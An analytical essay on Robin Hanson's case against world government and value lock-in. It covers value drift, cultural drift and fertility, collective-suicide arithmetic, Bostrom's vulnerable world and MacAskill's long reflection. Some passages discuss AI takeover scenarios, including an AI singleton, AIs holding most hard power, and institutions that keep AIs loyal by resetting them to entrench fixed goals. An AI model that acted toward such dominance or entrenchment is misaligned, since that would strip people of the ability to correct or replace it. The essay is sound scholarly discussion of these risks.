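# Robin Hanson's Critique of Global Coordination to Prevent Value Drift

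## Hanson's view of changing values and the proposals he opposes

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University known for his work on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He is also known for the phrase "the Great Filter", his name for everything that keeps dead matter from becoming a civilization visible across space. His university profile, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists AI risk, the worldwide fall in fertility and "cultural drift" as his recent subjects.

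Hanson thinks a central body strong enough to stop humanity's values from changing, or to hold back AI everywhere, would put civilization in danger. He prefers decentralized competition among many independent powers and cultures, none of which can set the rules for all. Many of his opponents agree that such a body would be dangerous, but they fear uncontrolled change more.

Value drift is change over time in what people, institutions or AIs care about, away from what an earlier generation valued. For example, a family's values have drifted if it tended its ancestors' graves for three centuries but no longer knows where they are. A world government is an authority that can enforce its decisions everywhere on Earth, such as an agency that could close a laboratory in any country against the wishes of that country's rulers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader and covers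 any single decision-making agency at the highest level, whether a government, an AI or a binding common code. An AI that no state could resist would be a singleton even if it had no formal role in government.

Value lock-in is a point after which the values that guide civilization stop changing. A world state would reach it if it built its creed into the machines running its schools and courts, with no way to amend it. An AI pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI, by one firm or by agreement among many. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (May 2023), Hanson quoted polling in which 69% of Americans appeared to support a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development.

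### Fear of AI as fear of the future

Hanson worked out the first part of his case that spring in a series of recorded conversations. He had been puzzled by a forecasting exercise in which Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction, how likely AI was to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 3.9% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Hanson had heard that long discussion brought the two groups closer together on the other dangers in the exercise but not on AI, and he wanted to know what their underlying disagreement was.

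Hanson's talks with the AI researcher Katja Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz contain most of the argument. The game designer Frank Lantz wrote up both talks in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. He edited, compressed and paraphrased the speakers, so his account is a guide to their positions, not their exact words.

Hanson's premise is that human values have already changed enormously. When Mowshowitz asked for examples, Hanson listed what an ancient visitor would dislike about modern people: they have dropped the visitor's gods, neglect family lineage, talk back to elders and authority, and rank romance above devotion to family. Attitudes to work have also changed. Hanson says that farmers' values replaced foragers' values, and that people partly returned to foragers' values as they escaped the farmers' poverty, so they now accept hierarchy and obedience at the office but live more like foragers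 at home.

Grace suspected that these changes were superficial and that core values, such as the wish to be happy, stay the same. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubted that anyone could identify the core values, asking whether a person wants profits in order to be liked or wants to be liked in order to make profits. Grace agreed that people often cannot tell.

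Hanson thinks argument has played a small part in changing people's values. In his view, conditions change, some practices succeed in the new conditions and spread, and people mostly go along with the world they find themselves in. In his summary of the conversations, he credits reason with "only a modest influence". Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought that an ancient Greek or Egyptian, once over the shock, would endorse much of what we now believe, including the rejection of slavery, and that someone who had worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would stop on learning that there were none. Neither man had a way to measure how much argument contributed. The question matters because William MacAskill's ideal of a "long reflection", a long, safe period of moral debate before any irreversible choice, is worth much less if debate rarely changes anyone's mind.

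If changing conditions drive values, then values should keep changing without AI, and faster than before. Hanson told Mowshowitz that the world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, whereas a few hundred years ago doubling took 1,000 years. Output grows about a hundredfold in a century at the modern rate, compared with about 7% at the older rate. Genetic engineering and mind-reading technology would add more ways to change what people want. Hanson therefore argued to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that anyone who expects AI to push values out of bounds must also believe that some human core would have kept our biological descendants' values within bounds. He sees no such core, and concludes that most fear of AI may be fear of future change in general. Later that month he turned this argument into an exercise for his blog's readers, titled "To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI".

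Hanson thinks people miss this because they treat AI as an alien "other", and feel more loyal to "us" the more different "they" seem. His evidence is that people who worry about AI also believe that human nature changes slowly, that AIs will be strange and deceitful, and that AI experience counts for little. This is weak evidence, because someone who believed on technical grounds that training produces alien minds would hold much the same views without any tribal feeling. Hanson himself allows that the causation runs both ways.

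Some of the fears voiced in the conversations also don't fit Hanson's description well. Aaronson was concerned about pace. In his view, people can accept 1% of change per generation, even if it adds up to a very different world, and still dread an abrupt takeover. Grace worried about a future run by processes that feel nothing and only make a number go up. That world would have nobody in it to hold values, so her fear isn't about values changing. Hanson answered that customers who cared about this would pay for AIs that have experiences, but Grace doubted that buyers would think about it much.

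### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the most careful answer to Hanson in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (January 2024). As Carlsmith reconstructs it, Hanson's argument is that people who worry about AI are wrong to think that AIs are more likely than future humans to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to produce a future without value. Hanson concludes that their extra fear of AIs is arbitrary favouritism towards our own group.

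Hanson's argument depends on the claim that these beliefs are false. He defends it by arguing that AIs will resemble us more than people worried about AI expect, and that future humans will resemble us less. Carlsmith thinks Hanson argues too little for the claim about AIs, because companies may train AIs to fit into human jobs without giving them anything like human values. Carlsmith adds that laws protecting people may no longer constrain AIs once AIs hold most of the hard power.

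The part about future humans interests him more. He grants, for the sake of argument, that human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants were like "paperclippers" to us (the paperclipper is the AI in a well-known thought experiment that turns everything it can reach into paperclips). He also grants that the world they made would be worthless by our values, even after we had understood it fully. If so, anyone who cares whether the future has value needs more control over it. Hanson would then have found a second source of the disaster that people fear from AI, which is no reason to worry less about either source.

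Hanson could naturally reply by asking whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values in advance. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test because nearly every creature is glad of the process that gave it its values. Even beings devoted to maximizing suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them. The better test is whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection, and perhaps they would. If someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and he came to agree, then blocking abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But that answer works only if reason guided the change, which Hanson denies. He seems left with the view that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, and that we should copy their restraint anyway.

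Carlsmith adds that more control does not have to mean freezing today's opinions, since people can leave room for moral progress that they would endorse on reflection. It does not have to involve brainwashing either. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create a paperclipper, diverting it to a button that will create somebody else does not tamper with anyone's mind. He admits that steering the values of future people still makes him uneasy, and he thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to this unease.

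The reply looks correct, since the fact that values have always changed is no evidence that the next change will be good. But even if we grant it, Hanson's case is stronger than it might appear, because making AIs safe would not be enough to stop drift. A reader commenting on Grace's post about the conversation, *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, observed that AIs aligned with us only as well as humans are with one another would keep drifting, and faster. Anyone who wants to stop drift therefore has to govern human culture as well as software, and do so continually.

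Hanson also told Mowshowitz that nobody can safely keep values from changing without controlling the whole world, because places that forbid change have lost out to places that allow it. He thought Grace's milder idea, a delay, was unlikely to matter in the long run. Mowshowitz broadly agreed that global governance carries enormous dangers, but said he would accept it to avoid an AI that destroyed everything good. Carlsmith gives a reason to want control but leaves open who could be trusted with it.

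### Cultural drift

By 2024 Hanson had his own fear about changing values, based on evolutionary reasoning. He uses "cultural drift" to mean change in a culture's norms that selection no longer corrects, so that the norms may stop helping the culture survive and grow. He calls a norm "adaptive" when it helps the people who hold it to persist, grow or be copied. He doesn't mean it as praise, since even a custom of raiding the neighbours can be adaptive in this sense.

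In an interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), Hanson said that culture keeps working when there is enough variety among cultures, strong enough selection between them, and little drift within each. The 1700s had all three. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures lived with poverty, war and famine. A village whose customs turned against hard work or raising children soon did worse than its neighbours, and the customs of successful villages spread without anyone having to understand why they worked.

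Then nation-states absorbed the peasant cultures, and the nations merged into something close to one world culture. Few distinct cultures remain for selection to act on. Wealth and peace keep a culture alive even when its norms serve it badly, and people honour the activists who change norms. Hanson thinks norms now change at random or for the worse.

In a 2024 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson used "drift" for any change that falls outside two categories. The first is change that follows an old, tested program, as when animals behave differently in winter or in a crowd. The second is change that happens because successful groups displace others. He guesses that a thousand unchecked drift changes are harmful on balance, much as uncorrected copying errors would be in DNA, but he does not claim to know that any particular one is harmful.

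Hanson's best small-scale evidence comes from companies. Managers can fire almost anyone and could make fortunes by keeping their firm's culture healthy, yet firms' cultures still decay. Industries improve mostly because good firms replace bad ones. Jim Rutt, the host, who had led two corporate turnarounds, guessed that about a third of such efforts succeed. Nobody has a manager's powers over a whole civilization, though Hanson concedes that cultures on that scale may behave differently from firms.

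Hanson also has a weaker argument from biology. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, Hanson holds that evolution between species contributes more to adaptation than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. The textbook account gives the larger role to selection among individuals of one species. If that account also holds for culture, selection within a single world culture could still separate good practices from bad, at least where one person or one town can try a practice alone.

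Hanson's main example of a maladaptive trend is falling fertility. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* he calls it the clearest case, because healthy species do not shrink in number when they have plenty and peace. He told The Generalist that about half a dozen social trends lie behind it, including longer schooling, more parental attention to each child, less help from grandparents, weaker religion, and a shift from marriage as the "cornerstone" of a life to marriage as the "capstone" of an established one. He said gender equality also contributes.

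The decline in births is real, but it does not by itself show that cultural selection has weakened. Hanson gives a rival explanation, that old habits are misfiring in new surroundings. Contraception lets people satisfy the usual norms about sex and fun with fewer children, and pensions provide support that the old once got from their grown children. Either would reduce births even if cultures competed vigorously. The drift theory adds that these misfires now take longer to correct. Hanson asked five large language models how much faster a healthy process would correct them. The median answer was about 5.5 times, so a fault that once took 50 years to fix would now take 275. This estimate rests on only five guesses, from systems trained on much the same text.

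One of his readers objected that some groups still have many children and will outgrow the rest, which is how cultural evolution works. Hanson can accept that, but he complains that the process has become slow. He also points to the Greeks and Romans, who in his account grew rich and numerous, had fewer children and then decayed. That parallel is awkward for him, because the ancient world had many cultures and frequent wars. If Rome drifted anyway, a divided world does not save the society that drifts, but only allows other societies to continue.

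### Two different fears

Carlsmith and Mowshowitz worry that values will move away from the ones we hold, or would hold after reflection, while Hanson worries that they will move away from the ones that let a civilization last. For example, a country could stay exactly as tolerant and secular as its citizens now wish while its women have 1.2 children each. A stable population needs about 2.1, so each generation would be about 57% the size of the one before, and after four generations about a tenth of the original number would remain. The country's values would not have drifted, but by Hanson's standard its culture would be failing. If a devout, patriarchal neighbour with large families then moved into the empty towns, the first country's citizens would have called that a moral catastrophe. Hanson would have to call the neighbour's culture adaptive, though not necessarily good.

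The remedies also differ. Locking in today's values would reassure someone who fears losing them, but it would make the damage permanent if those values are shrinking the population.

Hanson's emphasis has shifted. According to Lantz, Hanson's most confident prediction in 2023 was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances, and his fear was that a frightened civilization would agree to stop changing and never leave the solar system. In March 2025, he told The Generalist that he had taken up the subject of fertility two years earlier and decided after about eight months that culture was the underlying problem, which would have been around late 2023. In an essay quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he describes feeling "betrayed and adrift", no longer able to stay loyal to a culture he sees as broken. By 2025, he expected civilization to peak soon and then fall. Hanson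 (2026) wrote in October that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

Hanson has not given up his earlier case, and a September 2026 post is titled "Don't Other AIs". He also still makes his prediction about adapted descendants, though in a grimmer form. Daniel Faggella, introducing his interview *Robin Hanson*, describes Hanson's warning that the present world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive successor will replace it.

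Hanson's newer view complicates his older one. In 2023 he told Mowshowitz that competition among places nobody controlled had driven change through most of history, and asked whether anyone dared to throttle it. Two years later he believed that wealth, peace and close contact had already throttled it, even though the world had nearly two hundred states and no world government. So by his own account, separate governments have not been enough to keep cultures different.

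## The argument that a world government could destroy everyone

Another reason Hanson wants many separate powers is that if one destroys itself, the others remain. He made this argument in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, a November 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

The post starts with a single person whose mood changes every month, and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs a thousand months in a row without such a mood. Hanson says it helps that a mind has parts that disagree. In many months, some part of a person may want to die, but that part rarely gets a majority.

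Hanson then argues that a nation in a nuclear standoff survives only as long as nobody who can launch its weapons falls into a suicidal mood, or into one of the many other moods that lead to the same result through bad judgement and a refusal to listen. The danger grows with the number of people who can launch and with how often their moods change. Once a power is large enough to destroy civilization along with itself, its risk of suicide becomes everyone's risk. A world government would be in that position for as long as it lasted, and Hanson wants civilization to last trillions of years. If such a government's mood changed once a second, it would need about 10^20 safe moods in a row to last a trillion years.

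In a decentralized world, by contrast, if one power destroys itself, others take over its territory and resources. Hanson expects people to centralize anyway, because a central government can solve pressing problems, and because powerful interests can capture it and ambitious people can lead it. He thinks the choice will look wise for a long time. His tentative best guess is that the danger of a world government destroying everyone is the largest part of the great filter still ahead of us.

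His argument rests mostly on the arithmetic, and his evidence about how rulers behave is thin. He cites Denethor in *The Lord of the Rings*, the deranged general in *Dr. Strangelove*, and a list of historical mass suicides in which leaders took whole communities with them. He also doesn't treat the danger as urgent. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a later Overcoming Bias post, he says existing forms of government don't seem up to managing a whole world, so a world government created soon probably wouldn't last long. But elsewhere on Overcoming Bias he points out that a world government would have no outside threats and so could more easily preserve itself, even if it did harm. Such a government could run the risk of destroying everyone for a very long time.

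### The arithmetic

If the chance of self-destruction in each period is p, and the periods are independent, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − p)^n. With a 1% risk each month, Hanson's moody individual has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of reaching 83. An even chance would require a monthly risk of no more than about 1 in 1,440.

One Overcoming Bias reader applied the same formula to a world government. The reader assumed that a suicidal mood would have to last a year before the government acted on it, and used a suicide rate for individuals, 13.42 per 100,000 a year. A government with that risk would have a 98.7% chance of lasting 100 years but only a 26.1% chance of lasting 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting a trillion years, it would need an annual risk of about 7 in 10 trillion, nearly 200 million times lower.

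The suicide rate is only a placeholder, since nobody knows the right figure for a government. Another reader objected that a government that kills its subjects commits mass murder, not suicide, so the two rates may be unrelated. Hanson's argument still holds, because a smaller constant risk only delays destruction. If the risk were a hundred times lower, the government's chance of survival would fall to 26.1% after a million years instead of 10,000.

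But if the risk started at the reader's figure and halved every century, the government would have about a 97% chance of never destroying itself. Hanson's argument therefore works only if the risk stays above some minimum. He suggests that moods and sanity will change over ever shorter periods, which would mean more chances to fail. But a mood that lasts a second is much less dangerous than one that lasts a year, unless somebody has built a machine that can end the world in a second. One reader asked why a world government with no enemies would build such a machine.

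### One power against ten

Hanson gives no figures for a world of many powers, so the following ones are made up for illustration. Suppose there are ten powers, each with the reader's annual risk, and that these risks are independent.

| World | Chance that anyone survives 10,000 years | Chance that anyone survives 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One power | 26% | 1 in 670,000 |
| Ten powers, each able to destroy only itself, with no resettlement | 95% | 1 in 67,000 |
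| The same ten powers, with survivors resettling lost regions every century | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Ten powers, any of which can destroy all | 1 in 670,000 | Practically zero |

Having ten powers instead of one helps a great deal for 10,000 years, but without resettlement all ten are almost certainly gone by 100,000 years. If survivors refill every empty region by the end of each century, everyone dies only if all ten powers fail in the same century, and the chance of that happening even over a trillion years is less than 1 in 500 million. On these assumptions, Hanson is right that competition is a robust long-term protection, and most of that protection comes from resettlement.

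If any of the ten powers can destroy all the others, having more powers increases the danger. Civilization then runs ten risks a year instead of one, so merging the ten into a world government would make it safer unless that government was more than ten times as dangerous as each of them. Hanson himself says the danger from nuclear weapons grows with the number of people who can push the button.

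Shared shocks also weaken the case for many powers. Suppose a common cause, such as a disease or an ideology that spreads everywhere, has a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying every power at once. Civilization would then last at most about a million years on average, even with a thousand powers. This complicates Hanson's argument because he believes the world's national cultures have largely merged into one. Countries whose elites read and admire the same things might well fall into the same bad mood at the same time.

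### The readers' objections

Several objections from Overcoming Bias readers concerned weapons. One compared nation states to a gun in the house. This reader argued that people who fear their own suicide shouldn't keep a gun, and that if humanity fears mass death, it should disarm by ending nation states and their wars. Another pointed out that the United States and Russia already have enormous destructive power, and that a world government might reduce the number of actors with such power. A third replied that a world government would disarm the rivals but arm its own enforcers, and that killing everyone would take detailed monitoring and control that war doesn't provide. That is a fair reply, though a force large enough to put down a rebellion need not be large enough to kill everyone.

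Other readers doubted that a world government would ever want to destroy itself. Most of the mass suicides on Hanson's list happened when a community had lost a battle and preferred death to capture, and a world government would have no foreign army to lose to. It could still lose a civil war, and a regime about to fall might try to take everyone with it. One reader said that no suicidal cult had ever come close to taking over a country. Others offered partial counterexamples, including Hitler's thoughts near the end of his life of destroying Germany, the famine that followed a religious mania among the Xhosa of southern Africa, and Maoist China. Some people survived in every case. A minority of the Xhosa refused to join in, and China's population recovered. Still, the examples are evidence that governments sometimes inflict ruin on their own people.

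The readers' best objection was that a bad mood has to persist before it becomes policy. In the United States, it may take years of elections before people who share a new mood hold a majority in Congress. Public opinion also tends to move in small steps, with forces pulling it back from extremes. Good institutions can exploit this by requiring several bodies to agree, which applies Hanson's own point about the divided mind to a constitution. If two independent bodies, each with the reader's annual risk, both had to turn suicidal in the same year, the annual danger would fall to about 1 in 55 million. With four such bodies, the government would have about a 0.03% chance of failing Hanson's trillion-year test.

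The weakness is again the assumption that the four bodies are independent. If one party fills them all, or one ruler purges them, they no longer check one another. Hanson could reasonably say that rival states have stronger reasons to stay independent than the departments of a single government do.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom was making nearly the opposite case at the same time, in a paper he released in 2018 and published in a journal the following year. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic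 default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and that no threat of punishment would deter them. Among eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 bombers. No single bomber could destroy everyone, but together they could wreck civilization, so dispersing power would be a disaster. In another example, rival states come to believe that whoever strikes first will survive.

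The general remedy would combine intense policing within states with a global authority able to make any state comply. For the policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. This might cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He also suggests that the authority might keep some nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rearm in secret. Hanson's commenter was worried about this sort of arsenal.

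Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, while Hanson is talking about the destruction of everyone. A world government could prevent several disasters of the kind Bostrom describes and still destroy everyone much later.

One of Bostrom's own categories, technologies with hidden dangers, also supports Hanson's argument. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. If a similar error ever hid a fatal danger, even a perfectly coordinated world would go ahead with the test, because its leaders would believe that the benefits outweighed the risks. Bostrom accepts that global governance could create a "single point of failure", although he is thinking mainly of a bad regime that nobody can remove. He leaves open whether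 his hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of a world authority would outweigh its dangers.

Hanson replied to Bostrom on 16 November 2018 in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also on Overcoming Bias. Bostrom had said little about the downsides of stronger governance because, he said, people already knew them well. Hanson argued that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits should look for unfamiliar dangers too, and pointed to his own recent posts. He also doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive, since nobody had shown him a data series showing this for guns, germs, hacking or anything similar. He later added a remark by the futurist Anders Sandberg, who had found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 are about equally lethal per dollar and that heavy weapons need large support teams. A reader objected that thieves don't pay what it cost to build a weapon.

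The missing trend is a good reason to doubt that easy nuclear bombs, or anything like them, are on the way. It has little bearing on the danger from great powers, which had 70,000 nuclear warheads between them at the peak of the Cold War. Hanson also warns in his reply that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that very unlikely extremes are a poor guide to policy. But a government that must stay sane for a trillion years is itself an extreme case. Hanson admits that it may be very hard to weigh extreme scenarios that favour more governance against those that favour less, and suggests working on better methods of governance in the meantime.

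### The "time of perils"

*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, argues directly that a world authority would help humanity survive. Jebari and Adler defend the idea that the risk of extinction is unusually high now but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity gets through the next few centuries. They begin with the same arithmetic as Hanson. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If every century were as dangerous, the chance of disaster within 1,000 years would be 84%, even without a world government.

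Jebari and Adler expect a world authority to reduce this risk by making war between great powers less likely and ending the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous weapons carelessly. The Soviet Union, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and its biological weapons programme accidentally released anthrax in 1979. The authority could also organize a joint response to pandemics and asteroids. In *Will World Government Rot?*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson also lists the suppression of wars between states as a benefit of global governance, but he lists a higher risk of global suicide as a drawback.

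The reader's estimate implies that a world government would have about a 1.3% chance per century of destroying everyone, compared with Ord's 17% estimate of existential risk this century. A government with that risk would make this century safer even if it removed only a tenth of the danger Ord sees. Both figures are guesses, but they suggest that Hanson's argument is weak for the next century or two. It becomes stronger later if the other dangers decline and the government's own risk does not.

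Jebari and Adler claim only that the centuries, and perhaps millennia, after the present dangerous period are likely to be survivable. They say their argument may not support the hope of lasting a billion or a trillion years. They answer objections that a world authority might come too late, fall apart or make little difference, but they never consider that it might itself destroy humanity. They do describe a federal system, proposed by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, that would reduce this risk. It has no single world state, and several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use weapons of mass destruction. Hanson's argument applies much less to that system than to a government with one chain of command.

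The choice between one power and many depends mostly on whether a power that destroys itself can also destroy everyone else. Hanson's decentralized world is far safer in the long run if others survive and can resettle what the fallen power leaves behind, but every additional independent power adds to the danger if one can destroy them all. Jebari and Adler think that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, would probably not threaten human extinction, but that a war between great powers might. So most of today's states could collapse without ending civilization, but perhaps a few could not. Those few would remain a danger to everyone unless weapons became less destructive or people lived too far apart for one war to reach them all, as they might if they settled other stars.

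## How limits on competition could freeze values or block expansion

A world government could do harm by lasting, even if it never destroyed anyone. It might permanently fix one set of values or keep people from settling other stars.

Hanson took up the first of these dangers in August 2022, when the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson agrees with most of the book, including MacAskill's view that preventing extinction matters a great deal because the future may be very big. He disagrees about value lock-in and complains that MacAskill mixes up two ways it could happen.

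### Takeover and competition

In one scenario, an immortal power with unchanging values takes over the world and stops anyone from departing from those values. In the other, independent groups keep competing in a stable universe until the fittest values are the most common. For example, if settlers who prize speed always reach new land first, people who prize speed will eventually own most of the land, without anyone deciding on that outcome.

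MacAskill's boldest predictions are about one ideology taking over the world, perhaps within this century. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task about as well as a person, could make this possible. An AGI could copy itself exactly, so it could outlast any machine it ran on. Rulers could give AGIs goals like their own, write fixed goals into them, or upload their own minds. Once one ideology ruled everywhere, there would be no rivals left to replace it.

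Yet the rules MacAskill proposes mostly restrain competition. His ideal is the long reflection, and he thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on it before locking in any values or spreading across the stars. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects proposals from others that range from centuries to millions of years. The delay seems small to people who expect a very long future. If civilization lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of debate would take up 0.001% of that time.

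MacAskill wants people to keep living in different ways in the meantime. He favours political experiments, free speech and fairly free migration. Migration gives some evidence of which societies are better to live in, but he denies that a society is morally better because it grows faster or has more children. He suggests international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous. He acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

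Hanson objects that a body strong enough to enforce such rules could itself freeze everyone's values. He guesses that competition may make values converge in the long run, but that they will converge much faster if central bodies gain the power to regulate competition. In his 2021 post, he had argued more broadly that many small choices, each reversible, add up within a few decades to changes that would be impractical to undo. In his view, preventing such changes for centuries would take a far more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war would. People might also come to see their static world as ideal, and the stasis might never end if a small group could veto ending it.

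The population limit shows how intrusive enforcement could become. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay critical of MacAskill's plan, points out that the United States and its close allies are so powerful that they might have to halt immigration at once. Migration would then no longer show where people prefer to live, which was MacAskill's reason for wanting it. People might also rush into any country close to its limit. If a country was growing through births, the authority would have to restrict births.

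Hanson is right about the danger of such powers, but the two processes he separates can overlap. MacAskill warns that without any regulation, the ideologies that build the strongest armies and try to eliminate their rivals would suppress all the others. In that case, competition would end in a takeover. Hanson thinks regulation would lead to a takeover sooner, but he says this is a guess.

### Debate without competition

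Hanson also expects little from the debate itself, because he thinks deliberation has done little to change values so far. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that people may reason worse once competition stops. A tribe with foolish enough beliefs fails at hunting, and a firm with foolish beliefs loses money. Without such checks, ideas can spread because they are fun to believe or because believers punish doubters. If the economy also stops growing, most gains come at someone else's expense, and people will use moral arguments to win them. The essay mentions Japan's centuries of isolation, which produced no great advance that its author knows of.

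The obvious objection is that hunting and trade test beliefs about the physical world, while the long reflection is about right and wrong, and an army can win while fighting for a cruel cause. The essay replies that practical work teaches habits of careful thought that people can apply to moral philosophy. That is plausible, but Japan is only one case, and the essay concedes that MacAskill may not intend to stop economic growth.

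AI researchers have discussed a compromise in which loyal AIs compete on people's behalf while people take their time deciding what they want, so that aggressive rivals can't overrun them. But this would also protect a community that convinced itself of nonsense from the consequences, so the compromise gives up some of the competitive discipline that Hanson values. Settling the stars is harder to combine with a shared debate, because some ships would travel too far for their crews ever to rejoin it. This is a reason to hold the debate first, as MacAskill wants.

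### Whether AI could hold values still

Hanson also replies to MacAskill that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values fixed. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, he explains that software rots even though it doesn't age, because new features and new hardware tangle together parts of a program that were once separate. Later changes then take more and more work, until somebody discards the program and writes another. Legal systems grow tangled in much the same way. Older firms are no more likely to die in a given year than young ones, but they grow more slowly.

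*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on the website of the research group Forethought, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Such an institution would first have to store its goals without error, which it could do by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. If each copy of one digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies in many places so that no single meteor could hit them all.

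The institution would have to keep its AIs loyal, even though learning about the world might change their goals. For a hard decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, or several copies that learn the facts in different ways and then debate. It could frequently reset the AIs that do its ordinary work. If some line of thought still made AIs disloyal, the institution could forbid it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

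Finally, the institution would have to hold off rivals. If it already dominated the world, it could build loyal AIs in far greater numbers than its opponents, and could watch for anyone making weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power or trying to leave for uninhabited space.

*AGI and Lock-in* presents its case for storage and defence as solid and its case for loyalty as less certain, because its arguments can't rule out every source of drift. Its most confident claim is that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years if it remained on Earth and gave up progress. It also argues that, barring interference by aliens, a society that stays stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, but it doesn't claim that people will probably build one.

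Hanson's examples are weak evidence against this design. Software rots because programmers keep adapting it, and a government that had banned novelty would have little to adapt to. A better objection is that votes and fresh copies remove only errors that differ from copy to copy. If every copy had the same flaw from the start, they would all give the same wrong answer.

Hanson also doubts "foom", the scenario where one AI improves so fast that it outgrows everyone else combined. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* answers that nobody can yet rule out very fast and concentrated progress. But the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't depend on foom, because most of the world's economic and military powers could agree to set up the institution and arm it. Hanson opposes that kind of global coordination, so *AGI and Lock-in* gives him a stronger reason to fear world government, but it also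 weakens his reply to MacAskill.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on the economics website Econlib (2005), asked whether totalitarian states had been short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China both became much milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can find successors who still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, the regime must let those successors learn from abroad or fall dangerously behind. But what they see abroad demoralizes them. A world government would have no freer neighbours, so Caplan considered moving towards one the great political danger.

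Three regimes are a small sample, and foreign armies ended Hitler's, rather than disillusioned heirs. One family has also ruled North Korea for three generations, despite having a much richer South Korea next door. Still, Germany's defeat supports the wider point that rival states can end a tyranny. Rulers who never died might also matter less than Caplan feared. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing. Coups and revolts would still threaten such a ruler, unless loyal AIs replaced the soldiers.

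### The great filter ahead

In July 2026, Hanson extended the argument to its longest timescale in *Our Likely Future Filter*. The universe has about 10^24 planets, yet we see no other civilizations, so he concludes that the great filter, whatever keeps planets from producing visible civilizations, must be enormous. He thinks a substantial part of it still lies ahead of us, and that this part is mainly the risk of a stable world government that forbids expansion.

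Hanson reaches this conclusion by extending two long-running trends. Talk, travel and trade have been merging the world's cultures, and states have become more capable, more centralized and involved in more areas of life. If both trends continue, they lead towards a fairly totalitarian world government that is good at suppressing dissent. Hanson thinks our civilization may fall first, but that the trends would resume in its successors and would also continue if AIs came to dominate society.

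He sees four places where this could end:

- **Free expansion.** Settlers leave the solar system under nobody's control, and the galaxy soon holds enough variety for healthy cultural evolution to restart.
- **Permanent catastrophe.** A disaster is so severe that no new civilization arises in the half billion years during which Earth can still support advanced life.
- **Controlled expansion.** Settlers leave, but Earth's government constrains them and their descendants so tightly that they can never challenge it or develop healthy cultures of their own.
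- **A closed Earth.** A government that has become effectively immortal lets no colonists leave.

Hanson thinks a closed Earth is the most likely of the three failures. A catastrophe would have to be extraordinarily thorough, because life could recover from even very large disasters, and he thinks a full nuclear war today would not be destructive enough. Controlling settlers across interstellar distances seems "crazy hard" to him. Keeping everyone inside one solar system would be easier, especially once invention has ended and the government only has to maintain what it has. The government would also have a motive, because colonists' descendants might return, strange and powerful, to contest control of Earth. In 2018, his tentative first choice for the remaining filter was a world government that destroyed everyone.

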